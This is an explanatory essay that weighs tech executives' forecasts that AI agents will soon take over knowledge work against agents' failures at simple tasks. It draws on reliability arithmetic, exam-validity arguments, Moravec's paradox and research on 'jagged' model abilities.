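# Forecasts that AI agents will replace knowledge workers, and their failures at simple tasks

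## What was forecast, what fails, and when the two would conflict

AI agents are language models that pursue a goal over several steps, using tools such as files, a web browser or a computer desktop. Since 2025, the heads of several companies that build them have forecast that AI will soon take over most office tasks, or half of junior office jobs. But people who try the agents keep finding that they fail at tasks most adults would call easy. Whether these failures count against the forecasts depends a good deal on what each forecaster claimed, because they forecast different things and gave different dates.

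Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has forecast that AI will automate professional work and has also admitted that an AI agent can fail at a simple task. In February 2026 he told the Financial Times that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most of the tasks that lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people do at a computer. His full wording appears in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. Two months earlier Bloomberg (2025) had asked him about an agent, still in development at Microsoft, that shops by typing and clicking in the user's browser. He admitted that it could buy the wrong thing, though the user could step in. In the same conversation he said that people could ask an AI to do pretty much any knowledge work task. His admission concerned one unfinished product, and he gave no figure for how often it went wrong.

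### Terms and measures

A definition of "agent" should not assume that agents can do human work. A neutral one is a language model that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, which includes agents that perform badly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an article built around one of the main forecasts, instead describes an agent as AI that can do the work of humans instantly and far more cheaply. Under that definition, a program that botches an errand is not an agent, and the forecast is nearly true by definition.

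A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, lets it read files, use tools and take actions. For instance, the harness gives the model the contents of a web page and turns the model's reply into a click. Microsoft's shopping agent asks the user's permission before each action, a rule developers can build into the harness. An agent may fail because of the model, the harness or how the two fit together, so the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another.

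Knowledge work is paid work whose inputs and outputs are mainly information, and people do most of it at a computer. A task is one piece of work with a result, such as a reconciled account or a draft contract clause. A job is the set of tasks that an employer pays one person to do and be responsible for. Much of the argument over Suleyman's forecast has been about whether he meant tasks or jobs.

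Language models do not give the same output every time, so testers often run an agent on each task more than once. They then report one or more of three figures. The share of single attempts that succeed is pass@1. The share of tasks on which at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the share on which all k succeed is pass^k. If an agent has the same chance p of success at every attempt on a task, and the attempts are independent, then for that task

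pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding all five times.

The measures also distinguish agents that score the same on a single attempt. An agent that always completes the same half of a test's tasks and never the other half scores 50% on pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5. An erratic agent with an even chance of completing any task on each attempt also scores 50% on pass@1, but 97% on pass@5 and 3% on pass^5. A user can give the predictable agent only the tasks it can do, but would need to check all of the erratic agent's work.

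The right measure depends on the work. Pass@k is a fair guide when a person or a program can easily pick out the good attempt and discard the rest, but a poor one for shopping, because an agent that buys the right present in one of five attempts has also bought four wrong ones.

### The forecasts and their wording

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in the next one to five years. He described this as a possibility, and his claim about job losses covered only entry-level jobs. The window runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so nobody can call the forecast wrong before it closes.

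He has returned to the subject often, and his message has varied. In an interview with Anderson Cooper in November 2025, he said that AI would first assist and later replace junior staff in finance, consulting and technology, again within one to five years, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers his later statements. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he sounded milder, saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands until it fills their time and they produce about ten times as much. This is a version of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently can increase the demand for it. In June he was more pessimistic again, arguing that lasting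 job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology and that governments should respond with measures such as wage insurance and a universal basic income.

Lichtenberg reports no withdrawal of the original figures, but the deadline has moved. Mynavi News' *Microsoft AI部門のCEO、AIによる雇用への影響は全体の約5%と投稿* (2026) gives the January version as half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, which would mean January 2031. The fair deadline is the first one, May 2030, because the deadline would never arrive if the five years restarted each time the forecast was repeated.

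Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has been less pessimistic than Amodei. He wrote in July 2026 that he did not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher a year later, at least not because of AI. Lichtenberg contrasts this with Amodei's warnings, but both could be right if unemployment stays flat in 2027 and is much higher by 2030. In September Anthropic outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) leads with the loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years. That is a scenario, something that could happen under stated conditions, and it covers all white-collar jobs, whereas Amodei's figure of half covered only junior ones.

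Suleyman's forecast is harder to interpret. Mynavi News calculates the deadline as February to August 2027, but The Irish Times' *Will artificial intelligence kill off the desk job?* (2026) notes that he may have meant either that AI would have taken over the work by then or only that it would be able to do it. Some press coverage applied the forecast to people rather than tasks. Fortune (2026), for example, gave law and business graduates 18 months before they were out of luck.

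In June 2026 the presenter of The Verge's podcast Decoder read the sentence back to Suleyman and asked whether he stood by the timeline (*Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*). Suleyman answered that he had said "tasks", which are parts of a job, and that a role need not disappear when AI takes over many of them. The presenter objected that the original sentence named whole professions and made no such distinction. Windows Central titled its article *Microsoft AI chief backtracks on job loss fears* (2026) but accepted in the text that readers had misconstrued him.

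Suleyman is right that he said "tasks" from the start, but he did retreat on which tasks he meant. In February he predicted human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks". By June his examples were sending an email, talking to a colleague and putting together a PowerPoint, and he expected people to spend more of their time on the parts of their work that need judgment. He neither repeated nor withdrew his predicted date.

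He went further in October 2026, when he recommended an essay by Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT. About two years earlier Acemoglu had estimated that AI could automate relatively simple office and cognitive tasks amounting to some 20% of the work in the US economy, and that firms would actually automate about a quarter of that, or 5% of all work, within ten years. Mynavi News suggests that this need not contradict the February forecast, because what AI is able to do and what firms choose to automate are different quantities. That reconciles only part of it. The 20% is already an estimate of what is technically possible, and "relatively simple" hardly describes most of what a lawyer does. (The two figures also have different bases, since Acemoglu counted all work, including the physical kind.)

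Alongside the recommendation, Suleyman wrote that even 99% accuracy is not enough for full automation, because the last 1% is the hard part (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Will AI Take Your Job?*, 2026). The formula for pass^k gives this some support, since an agent that gets each of 100 independent steps right 99% of the time will complete all 100 without an error in only 37% of runs.

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, gave an earlier date than either of them. In January 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that "probably in 2025" Meta and its competitors would have an AI that could effectively be a mid-level engineer able to write code. He expected the need for human coders to fall only "eventually", but Axios reported his forecast as a claim that mid-level coders would soon be unnecessary, perhaps within the year.

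Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2023 that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop" (Garicano, *Take the 'messy' job. It will pay off*). He did not say what share of jobs would go or by when, so no evidence could count against his forecast.

| Forecaster and date | What the forecast is about | Share | Deadline | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, about 2024 | All work in the US economy that firms automate | About 5% | About 2034 | Open |
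| Zuckerberg, January 2025 | An AI that can work as a mid-level software engineer | None given | End of 2025, "probably" | Passed |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Half ("could") | May 2026 to May 2030 | Window open |
| Suleyman, December 2025 | Christmas presents bought through an autonomous agent | None given | Christmas 2026 | Falling due |
| Suleyman, February 2026 | White-collar tasks done at a computer | Most | February to August 2027 | Open |
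| McCrory, July 2026 | US unemployment | No noticeable rise because of AI | July 2027 | Open |
| Anthropic scenario, September 2026 | White-collar jobs in the US | One in five ("could") | September 2030 | Open |

Only Zuckerberg's deadline has fully passed, and he named no test for judging the result. Whether his forecast came true depends on how much of an engineer's job he meant by "effectively". The earliest date in Amodei's forecast has also passed. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so what he forecast did not happen by that date, but the latest date is still more than three years away.

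Unlike the other forecasts, the Christmas forecast concerns an errand. In December 2025, Bloomberg's interviewer asked Suleyman whether she could be buying her presents through an autonomous agent a year later, and he said he was "pretty certain" of it. He expected the agent to work within six or 12 months, or 18 at worst, which would be June 2027.

Several of the executives have since softened their tone. Down To Earth's *The AI sword is falling on young job seekers* dates the change to May 2026 and attributes it to upcoming stock-market listings, a public backlash, and job losses that came more slowly than feared. The explanation about listings is the columnist's opinion, and Suleyman told Decoder that his beliefs had not changed. The reasons for the change are weak evidence of whether the original forecasts were right.

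### When a failure today counts against a forecast

Suleyman forecasts that AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks by August 2027 at the latest. If an agent orders the wrong present in December 2026, that doesn't contradict the forecast, because agents could improve before the deadline. The same mistake in August 2027 could also be consistent with it, because the forecast covers only most tasks. AI might by then handle four-fifths of an accountant's tasks and still be very bad at ordering presents.

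A critic who cites an agent's failure at a simple task as proof that the forecast is false must also show that the same weakness would keep agents from doing the professional work, and that it will last until the forecast's deadline.

Shared difficulty is the premise that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for a machine that can do harder ones. A person who can prepare a company's accounts can also order a scarf in the right colour. If the same is true of machines, an agent that orders the wrong colour cannot really prepare accounts, however good its accounts look in a demonstration.

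Dependence is the premise that nobody can do a knowledge job without the simple abilities that agents lack. It is a claim about what jobs require and doesn't compare how hard tasks are for humans and for machines. An accountant, for example, has to attach the right file to the right email, so an agent that often picks the wrong file cannot do the job, even if its grasp of tax law is superb.

Persistence is the premise that agents will still have today's failures on the date a forecast names. Under this premise, the agent that picks the wrong present in December 2026 will still pick wrong presents in August 2027.

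The critic needs persistence and either shared difficulty or dependence, but not all three. Without persistence, the failures observed today are not evidence of what agents will be unable to do by the deadline. Someone who refutes shared difficulty must still address dependence, because the critic can rely on that instead.

People who think that simple failures count against the forecasts accept persistence and at least one of the linking premises. Those who think that human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty deny shared difficulty. For example, nobody doubts that a pocket calculator can multiply ten-digit numbers just because it cannot tell a cat from a dog. This view leaves open whether dependence and persistence are true. Someone who holds it could still expect agents to be unemployable for years because offices happen to need the odd things that agents do badly.

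Supporters of the view that AI can take over tasks without replacing jobs accept that AI must be able to do the simple tasks in a job to replace the whole job, but not to automate many of the job's other tasks. AI can draft a report, for example, while a person sends it to the right client and answers for it. The subtitle of Platformer's *Google's James Manyika is betting that doomers are wrong about AI* expresses the same idea, that tasks are getting easier to automate and jobs are not. McCrory explains the calm labour market similarly. He calls AI "stubbornly jagged", meaning that its ability is uneven, and notes that Claude does not handle all the tasks of any occupation in O*NET, the US Labor Department's catalogue of jobs.

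Claude's users also seem to distinguish between AI doing their work and AI taking their jobs. In a June 2026 Anthropic survey reported by Mynavi News, more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work within 12 months, but only 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs in that time. On this view, agents' failures at simple tasks are evidence against Amodei's forecast, which is about jobs, but little evidence against Suleyman's, which is about tasks. Amodei could reply that an employer who gives nine-tenths of the tasks to AI may want fewer people for the rest.

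The forecasters mostly reject the idea that these failures will persist. Suleyman told Bloomberg that he was "very stoic" about the shopping agent's errors because he knew it would work within 18 months at worst. He was less confident in his October remark about the last 1%, where he conceded that some failures may last much longer than the rest.

How long a failure must last to count against a forecast depends on the forecast's deadline. A failure seen in December 2026 would have to last another two to eight months to count against Suleyman's, which is not long for a software fault. It may have to last nearly three and a half years to count against Amodei's.

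## The view that simple failures count against the forecasts

Some critics who cite agents' simple failures think that language models are the wrong kind of machine to replace office workers, so better language models won't help much. Others expect the technology to eventually replace these workers but think the executives' dates are far too early. The claim that the failures will persist is easier to defend if language models themselves are at fault, because the failures should then last until somebody invents another method, which may be long after May 2030.

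### Who doubts the method and who doubts the dates

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, argued in *9 reasons AI isn’t going to take your job (yet)* (2026) that AI is good at some things but not others, and so "can seldom entirely replace a human". He wrote that agents often make silly mistakes even on tasks that suit them, and that some of these mistakes are hard to detect. Models also still have trouble with charts, blueprints and other material that goes beyond language. He expects AI to replace people only after more radical advances, which could be a decade or more away. That would be 2036 or later, well after the dates forecast by Suleyman and Amodei.

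In 2025 Marcus had drawn a starker conclusion from language models' failures on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs that Herbert Simon solved with AI in 1957 and that first-semester students solve routinely. The blogger ayjay (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, quotes Marcus's verdict that the chances of such models reaching AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across the board) "seem truly remote". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that systems trained to predict text lack a working model of the world, and that human-level AI will need a different design.

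Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton who wrote the essay "AI as Normal Technology", dispute only the timing of the forecasts. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan said in a keynote in July 2026, printed in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He compared AI to the industrial revolution, but expects its effects to take decades because most of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. Agents are unreliable, firms have to fit them into existing systems, regulations forbid some uses, and models have no access to much of what professionals know. He doesn't think any single model release will remove them all. Tawil, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, calls people with this view "the patient", in contrast to "the alarmed", who expect AI to take over a large part of white-collar work within roughly a decade.

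Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and then spent five years on self-driving cars at Tesla, used to doubt the forecasts' dates. In October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that nobody gives agents an intern's work because "they just don't work". He called the problems tractable and guessed that solving them would take about a decade, a figure he admitted came from intuition.

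Karpathy changed his mind within months. By January 2026 he thought coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" the month before (The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*). His example was a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes and that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier (The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*). He added that agents still needed human judgment and oversight. In October 2026 he wrote that most professionals still saw only a modest uplift, while a small group were watching the curve go "vertical" (Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*).

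Karpathy's reversal is evidence against the claim that simple failures will persist. He had expected the problem to last a decade, but he says it eased dramatically in programming within about two months. His reversal is weaker evidence about other office work, where he thinks most people have seen little change.

### From passing an exam to doing a job

People's abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who passes a bar exam can almost certainly read an email, remember which client is on the phone and fill in a web form, so the examiners don't need to test these skills.

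Exam makers rely on this regularity more than most candidates realise. As an article in Communications of the ACM explains, they usually write a large bank of questions, try them out on a sample of people, and keep the ones that best separate stronger candidates from weaker ones. The theory behind this is item response theory. In a common version, the chance that a candidate answers a question correctly is

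P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the candidate's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply the question separates candidates just above that level from those just below it. Exam makers throw out questions with a low a. They estimate both a and b from people's answers, so nothing guarantees that the same values hold for a machine. A question may be hard for people because few of them remember an obscure rule, and easy for a model that met the rule many times in training.

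OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that this reveals very little about its ability to practise law. The exam relies heavily on subject knowledge, and language models are good at retrieving and applying memorised information. The two had made a similar point with Peter Henderson in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), writing that lawyers are not paid to answer bar exam questions all day. Eric Martínez re-estimated GPT-4's percentile and got a lower figure. According to the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, he thought that AI could speed up legal research but was less sure that it would be good at drafting documents or advising clients.

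People do infer from an AI passing a professional exam that it can do the job. Justin Curl, a Harvard law student writing with Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that researchers consider legal services especially vulnerable to AI, and that much of the profession seems to have agreed since GPT-4 passed the bar exam.

Simple failures are counterexamples to that inference. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport describes how ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a browser, spent 14 minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Any human who can pass the bar exam can use a drop-down menu, but this agent was built on a successor to GPT-4 and could not use this one. Evidently, a model can have the exam score without the ordinary abilities that accompany it in people.

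The bar exam may also be a poor guide to how good a human lawyer will be. Washington State has begun to offer other routes to a licence, and Washington State Bar News' *Admission by Portfolio Evaluation* (2026) cites several studies that found no link between exam performance and later effectiveness as a lawyer. This only slightly weakens the critics' argument, which needs the exam only to be a sign of the ordinary abilities in people. Studies of practising lawyers compare people who all have those abilities already, to see which of them will be good.

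The argument removes one reason for believing the forecasts but doesn't show that they are false. It also applies only to people who infer job performance from exam scores. It doesn't apply if an agent writes a brief from a real client's file and a lawyer checks it, because that tests legal work directly.

### Errors over many steps

When The New York Times tested agents on office jobs, it found that AI could excel at complex tasks and still be unreliable when put in charge of an entire job. Marcus responded that "Reliability is hard". The formula for pass^k, applied to the steps of one task instead of repeated attempts, shows why it might be. If an agent gets each of n steps right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake, it completes the whole task with probability

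p^n.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |

To complete a 50-step task nine times out of ten, an agent needs a success rate of 0.9^(1/50), or about 99.8%, at each step. Most steps in professional work are dull, such as opening the right file or copying a figure into the right cell. A failure at a simple task is therefore direct evidence about this per-step rate. The critic's argument requires only that long tasks depend on simple steps, not that simple and complex tasks are difficult for the same reasons.

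Narayanan and Kapoor's essay calls the general problem the "capability-reliability gap", and Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their view that it has been a major barrier to useful agents. The two and their colleagues have since tried to measure it in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026). They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose a great deal. The paper also points out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. That distinction matters for Suleyman's February forecast, which was of full automation and not just assistance.

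LeCun has used the same formula against language models themselves. In talks in 2023 he treated each token (a word or part of a word) as a step with a small chance of going wrong, which would make a long answer almost certain to fail. The formula does not allow for correcting errors, but the agent that built Karpathy's dashboard ran into problems along the way, solved them, and got the dashboard working.

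The assumption of independent mistakes is also too pessimistic. Two agents that both get 99% of steps right on average can complete very different shares of 100-step tasks. An agent that makes its mistakes at random completes 37% of them. An agent that makes no mistakes in nine runs out of ten, and gets only 90% of the steps right in the tenth, completes about 90%. Real agents probably fall in between, since a misunderstanding at the start of a task often causes a string of later errors.

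Retries can help as much. Suppose that an agent notices a fraction d of its mistakes, can undo them, and tries each of those steps once more. Its success rate per step then rises from p to

p + (1 − p) × d × p.

With p at 99% and 100 steps, an agent that catches half of its mistakes completes 60% of its tasks, and one that catches nine-tenths of them completes 90%. An agent that never checks its work stays at 37%. (Some mistakes, such as an email to the wrong client, cannot be undone.)

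So a lot depends on whether agents can tell when they have gone wrong. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately made tools fail in a fifth of cases, and most models coped well. Agents have a harder time noticing their own bad work, because no error message appears. To test this, the researchers asked agents after each task how confident they were. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched their overall success rate more closely. But an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated without identifying which attempts to redo. Recent models had generally improved at telling good attempts from bad ones in simulated customer service, but not noticeably on a broader set of research and file-handling tasks, where some of the newest were worse.

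The reply that agents can retry is therefore strongest where something outside the model can catch the mistake. When a program crashes, the agent can tell that it has more to do, but it gets no such signal when it writes the wrong notice period into a contract.

How fast p can rise also matters. Karpathy told Patel that progress is a "march of nines", in which going from 99% to 99.9% takes as much work as going from 90% to 99%. He saw a Waymo car give a perfect demonstration drive around 2014, but more than a decade later he still didn't consider self-driving finished. He said his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right needs about 1.7 more nines to reach 99.8%. At Tesla's pace that would take roughly three to four years, which is too slow for Suleyman's forecast and borderline for Amodei's.

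This is only an illustration, and the pace may well be wrong for office software. Karpathy granted that change comes much more easily in software than in the physical world. The formula also supports the forecasts. An agent with a 99% chance of success at each step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task, while one with a 99.9% chance has an even chance of completing a 693-step task. If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, each one lets agents handle tasks about ten times longer.

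### Correcting an employee and correcting a model

A new bookkeeper who files a supplier's invoices under the wrong account will probably get it right after her manager corrects her once. A language model does not learn this way, because using it does not change its weights, the numbers that its developer sets in training. In a new session it may make the same mistake again. Karpathy listed this among his main complaints in October 2025, when he told Patel, "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it."

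Memory features have since weakened the complaint. By 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants could save notes about a user or project, and the harness would give those notes to the model in later sessions. Coding agents also read a file of standing instructions before they start work, and users can add corrections to it. The model's weights don't change, but that may matter less than it seems. Karpathy compared what a model retains from training to a hazy recollection, and the text in front of it to working memory. A note that this supplier belongs under travel costs is in working memory, so the model can use it directly.

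The notes work best for facts and rules that somebody can write down. They help less with the judgment a trainee must learn to become a good colleague, such as knowing which of a client's complaints are serious. The manager may not be able to put this judgment into words, and a long file of special cases is a poor substitute for it. The harness also has to retrieve the right note at the right time, and the model has to recognize that it applies.

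Narayanan argued in his July keynote that people, unlike today's AI systems, can sleep on a problem and come back with a better way of thinking about it. He had expected researchers on continual learning, the study of models that keep learning after training, to be working on this, but found them mostly trying to stop models from forgetting old skills. He presented his explanation as a hypothesis that still needed testing.

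Developers also correct mistakes when they train the next version of a model, and each correction reaches every copy at once, whereas a manager has to train each new employee separately. But developers can only correct mistakes they hear about, and they are unlikely to train a model on one firm's filing habits.

Learning on the job matters more to Amodei's forecast than to the others. Employers hire junior staff partly for what they will be able to do in two years, so an agent that does a trainee's current tasks does not replace everything the employer is paying for. This may not matter to an employer who only wants this year's work done.

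### How the exam argument helps the forecasters

The best objection to the critics is that their argument about exams also works in reverse. If a model's bar exam score is no evidence that it can use a drop-down menu, then its failure with the menu is no evidence that it cannot do legal work. This follows from probability theory: if being able to do legal work does not change the chance that a model can use the menu, then being unable to use the menu does not change the chance that it can do legal work. It is therefore hard for the critics to claim both that a machine's abilities are independent of each other and that a silly mistake shows deep incapacity.

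Marcus calls AI "jagged", but he also inferred from one puzzle that language models were very unlikely to reach AGI. His best defence is that failures are more informative than successes, since a model may pass an exam only because it has memorised similar questions. This argument has some merit, but failures can have shallow causes too. An agent may get stuck at a menu only because its harness reads that website badly.

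In the October 2025 interview, Karpathy said that AI developers were building "ghosts", not animals, because models learn by imitating what people have put on the internet. He was wary of analogies between the two. On that view, what a failure would mean in a person is a bad guide to what it means in a model.

The objection does not affect the arguments from reliability and learning, which rest on the idea that finishing a job can depend on simple tasks. If a court accepts filings only through a web form with a drop-down menu, an agent that can write an excellent brief but cannot use the menu will need somebody else to file it.

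## The view that human difficulty is a poor guide to machine difficulty

Long before language models existed, roboticists doubted that tasks easy for people would also be easy for a machine that can do harder ones. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This observation is now known as Moravec's paradox.

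### Moravec's paradox and the office

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) gives the history behind the paradox. By 1965 computers could prove theorems in logic and geometry and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. At the time of the essay, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's top 100 chess players. A person had to type in the moves, and robots that could find and move the pieces were complex and unreliable.

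Moravec attributed this to evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. We don't notice the skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it in absolute terms, though this was hard to see before we had machines for comparison. He roughly estimated that an average computer in 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense.

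Moravec's explanation fits office errands only in part. Picking a date from a calendar on a web page takes some vision and pointing, which are old skills, but humans did not evolve to use web forms. By Moravec's reasoning, filling in a form should be closer to chess than to walking, and for a conventional program it is. A short script can fill in the same form thousands of times without error. In a 1997 passage reproduced in *AI: The Great Flood*, Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. The water had already driven out record clerks, while social interaction was one of the highest peaks. So the paradox applies best to the parts of office work that need common sense or involve other people, such as noticing that a client is annoyed.

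Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, applied the paradox to the whole economy in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). He argued that people call a skill easy when everyone is about equally good at it, and that people differ little in skills that evolution has refined for a long time. He therefore took a wide gap between the best person and the median person, given equal training, as a sign that AI could automate a task early. He expected AI to automate software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. He called this speculative, but the rapid progress in mathematics and programming since then fits it.

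His rule works less well for errands. Almost every adult can order a present online, so the gap between the median adult and the best is small. But the gap is small because designers made online shops simple to use, not because of natural selection. Erdil rejected the idea that human and machine difficulty are unrelated, since he thinks brains and artificial neural networks work in fundamentally similar ways.

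Arvind Narayanan, who doubts the forecasts' dates, also thinks Moravec's paradox is wrong. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he points out that nobody has tested it. A test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for AI. Researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, which are mostly easy for people and hard for AI, or the reverse. They ignore the many tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, and those that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices.

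This selection could produce the paradox on its own. Suppose 100 tasks are easy for both people and machines, 100 are hard for both, 100 are easy only for people and 100 are easy only for machines. Across all 400 tasks, human difficulty does not predict machine difficulty (the correlation is zero). If researchers discuss only the last two groups, the correlation is −1, and everything that is easy for people appears to be hard for machines.

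Narayanan argues well against the strong claim that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines. But the critics' opponents need only the weaker claim that human difficulty predicts machine difficulty badly, which his argument doesn't refute. His history of computer vision even supports it. Vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, deep learning made machines so much better at recognising objects that the task stopped being hard for them, although the age of the human skill hadn't changed.

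### Jagged frontiers and jagged intelligence

The current word for this unevenness, "jagged", comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. They randomly assigned 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group to do realistic work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in how to use it.

On a set of 18 tasks about inventing and marketing a new product, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks than those without it, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 40% better. Another task asked which of a company's brands deserved investment. Notes from interviews with staff contained details that changed the answer suggested by a spreadsheet. About 84% of the consultants without AI answered correctly. The share was 19 percentage points lower among those with AI, and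 short training did not prevent this.

The 19-point drop is not typical of AI use, because the researchers designed the brand task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They also measured people using the model, not the model alone, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Still, the consultants were professionals in their own field, and many did not notice that they had given the model a task it could not do.

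The word "jagged" soon spread from tasks to the models themselves. In a note titled *Jagged Intelligence*, posted on 25 July 2024, Andrej Karpathy pointed out that the best language models could solve complex maths problems yet struggled with "some very dumb problems". Models had ranked 9.11 above 9.9, made nonsensical moves at noughts and crosses, and counted two r's in "barrier". Mollick replied with a link to the consultants paper. *Phrase: Jagged Intelligence*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, concludes that the paper probably inspired Karpathy's term.

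How difficult a task is for a machine depends on how people built the machine. Narayanan gave noughts and crosses as an example of a game that is easy for both people and machines, and a few lines of ordinary code can play it perfectly. Moravec gave arithmetic as an example of what computers do best, yet a language model running on a far faster computer than those of his time could not compare two decimals.

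*How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) says that many of the failures Karpathy and others listed have since disappeared. Users keep finding new ones. When Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, told several chatbots that he needed to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive, they told him to walk.

### Gaps in the training text

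Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, adjusting its weights each time to make the actual next token more probable. Common patterns in the text affect the weights far more than rare ones, so the model becomes strong on subjects that people write about at length, such as law and programming, and weaker on what they rarely write down.

Metz notes that the internet records what people do online but contains comparatively little about the physical world. Few people have needed to write that a car must be at the repair shop to be repaired there. That may be why the chatbots recommended walking, but this is a guess.

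R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues measured the effect of common and rare text more directly in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the answer was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The steps are the same in both cases, so a person working letter by letter would find them about equally easy.

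Researchers at Apple changed the wording of school maths problems, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. One problem asked how many kiwis Oliver had picked over three days, and added that five of them were a bit smaller than average. The size makes no difference to the count, but all the models tested did substantially worse on problems with such additions. A likely reason, though the experiment doesn't establish it, is that textbook problems seldom contain a number that the pupil doesn't need.

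Developers also choose what to add to the training text. According to unsigned notes on a 2026 talk by Karpathy, also titled *Jagged Intelligence*, he claimed that GPT-4 played better chess than its predecessor largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data. If this second-hand anecdote is right, a model's surprising strengths can be as accidental as its gaps.

### Practice that a program can mark

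Developers now follow the first stage of training with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one, and training adjusts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The program marks maths problems by comparing the final answer with the known one, and programming problems by running the code against a set of tests.

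Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), says this kind of practice requires a task that can be restarted from the beginning and attempted a great many times, with each attempt rewarded automatically. His *2025 LLM Year in Review* describes the result as spikes of ability near the subjects where automatic marking works.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provided some of the clearest evidence for this in its 2025 paper on its R1 models. It took a model that had finished the first stage and trained it by reinforcement learning alone. The model's pass@1 score on the AIME, an American maths competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Since the starting model was the same, the reinforcement learning must have produced the gain.

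Results across many tests suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. VentureBeat reports that in Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, models solved 93% of the problems on the cybersecurity test Cybench, up from 15% in 2024, the steepest rise in the index. In Cybench's exercises, the solver has to find a hidden piece of text, so a program can mark the answers instantly. But developers also care a lot about programming and security and may have put more work into them.

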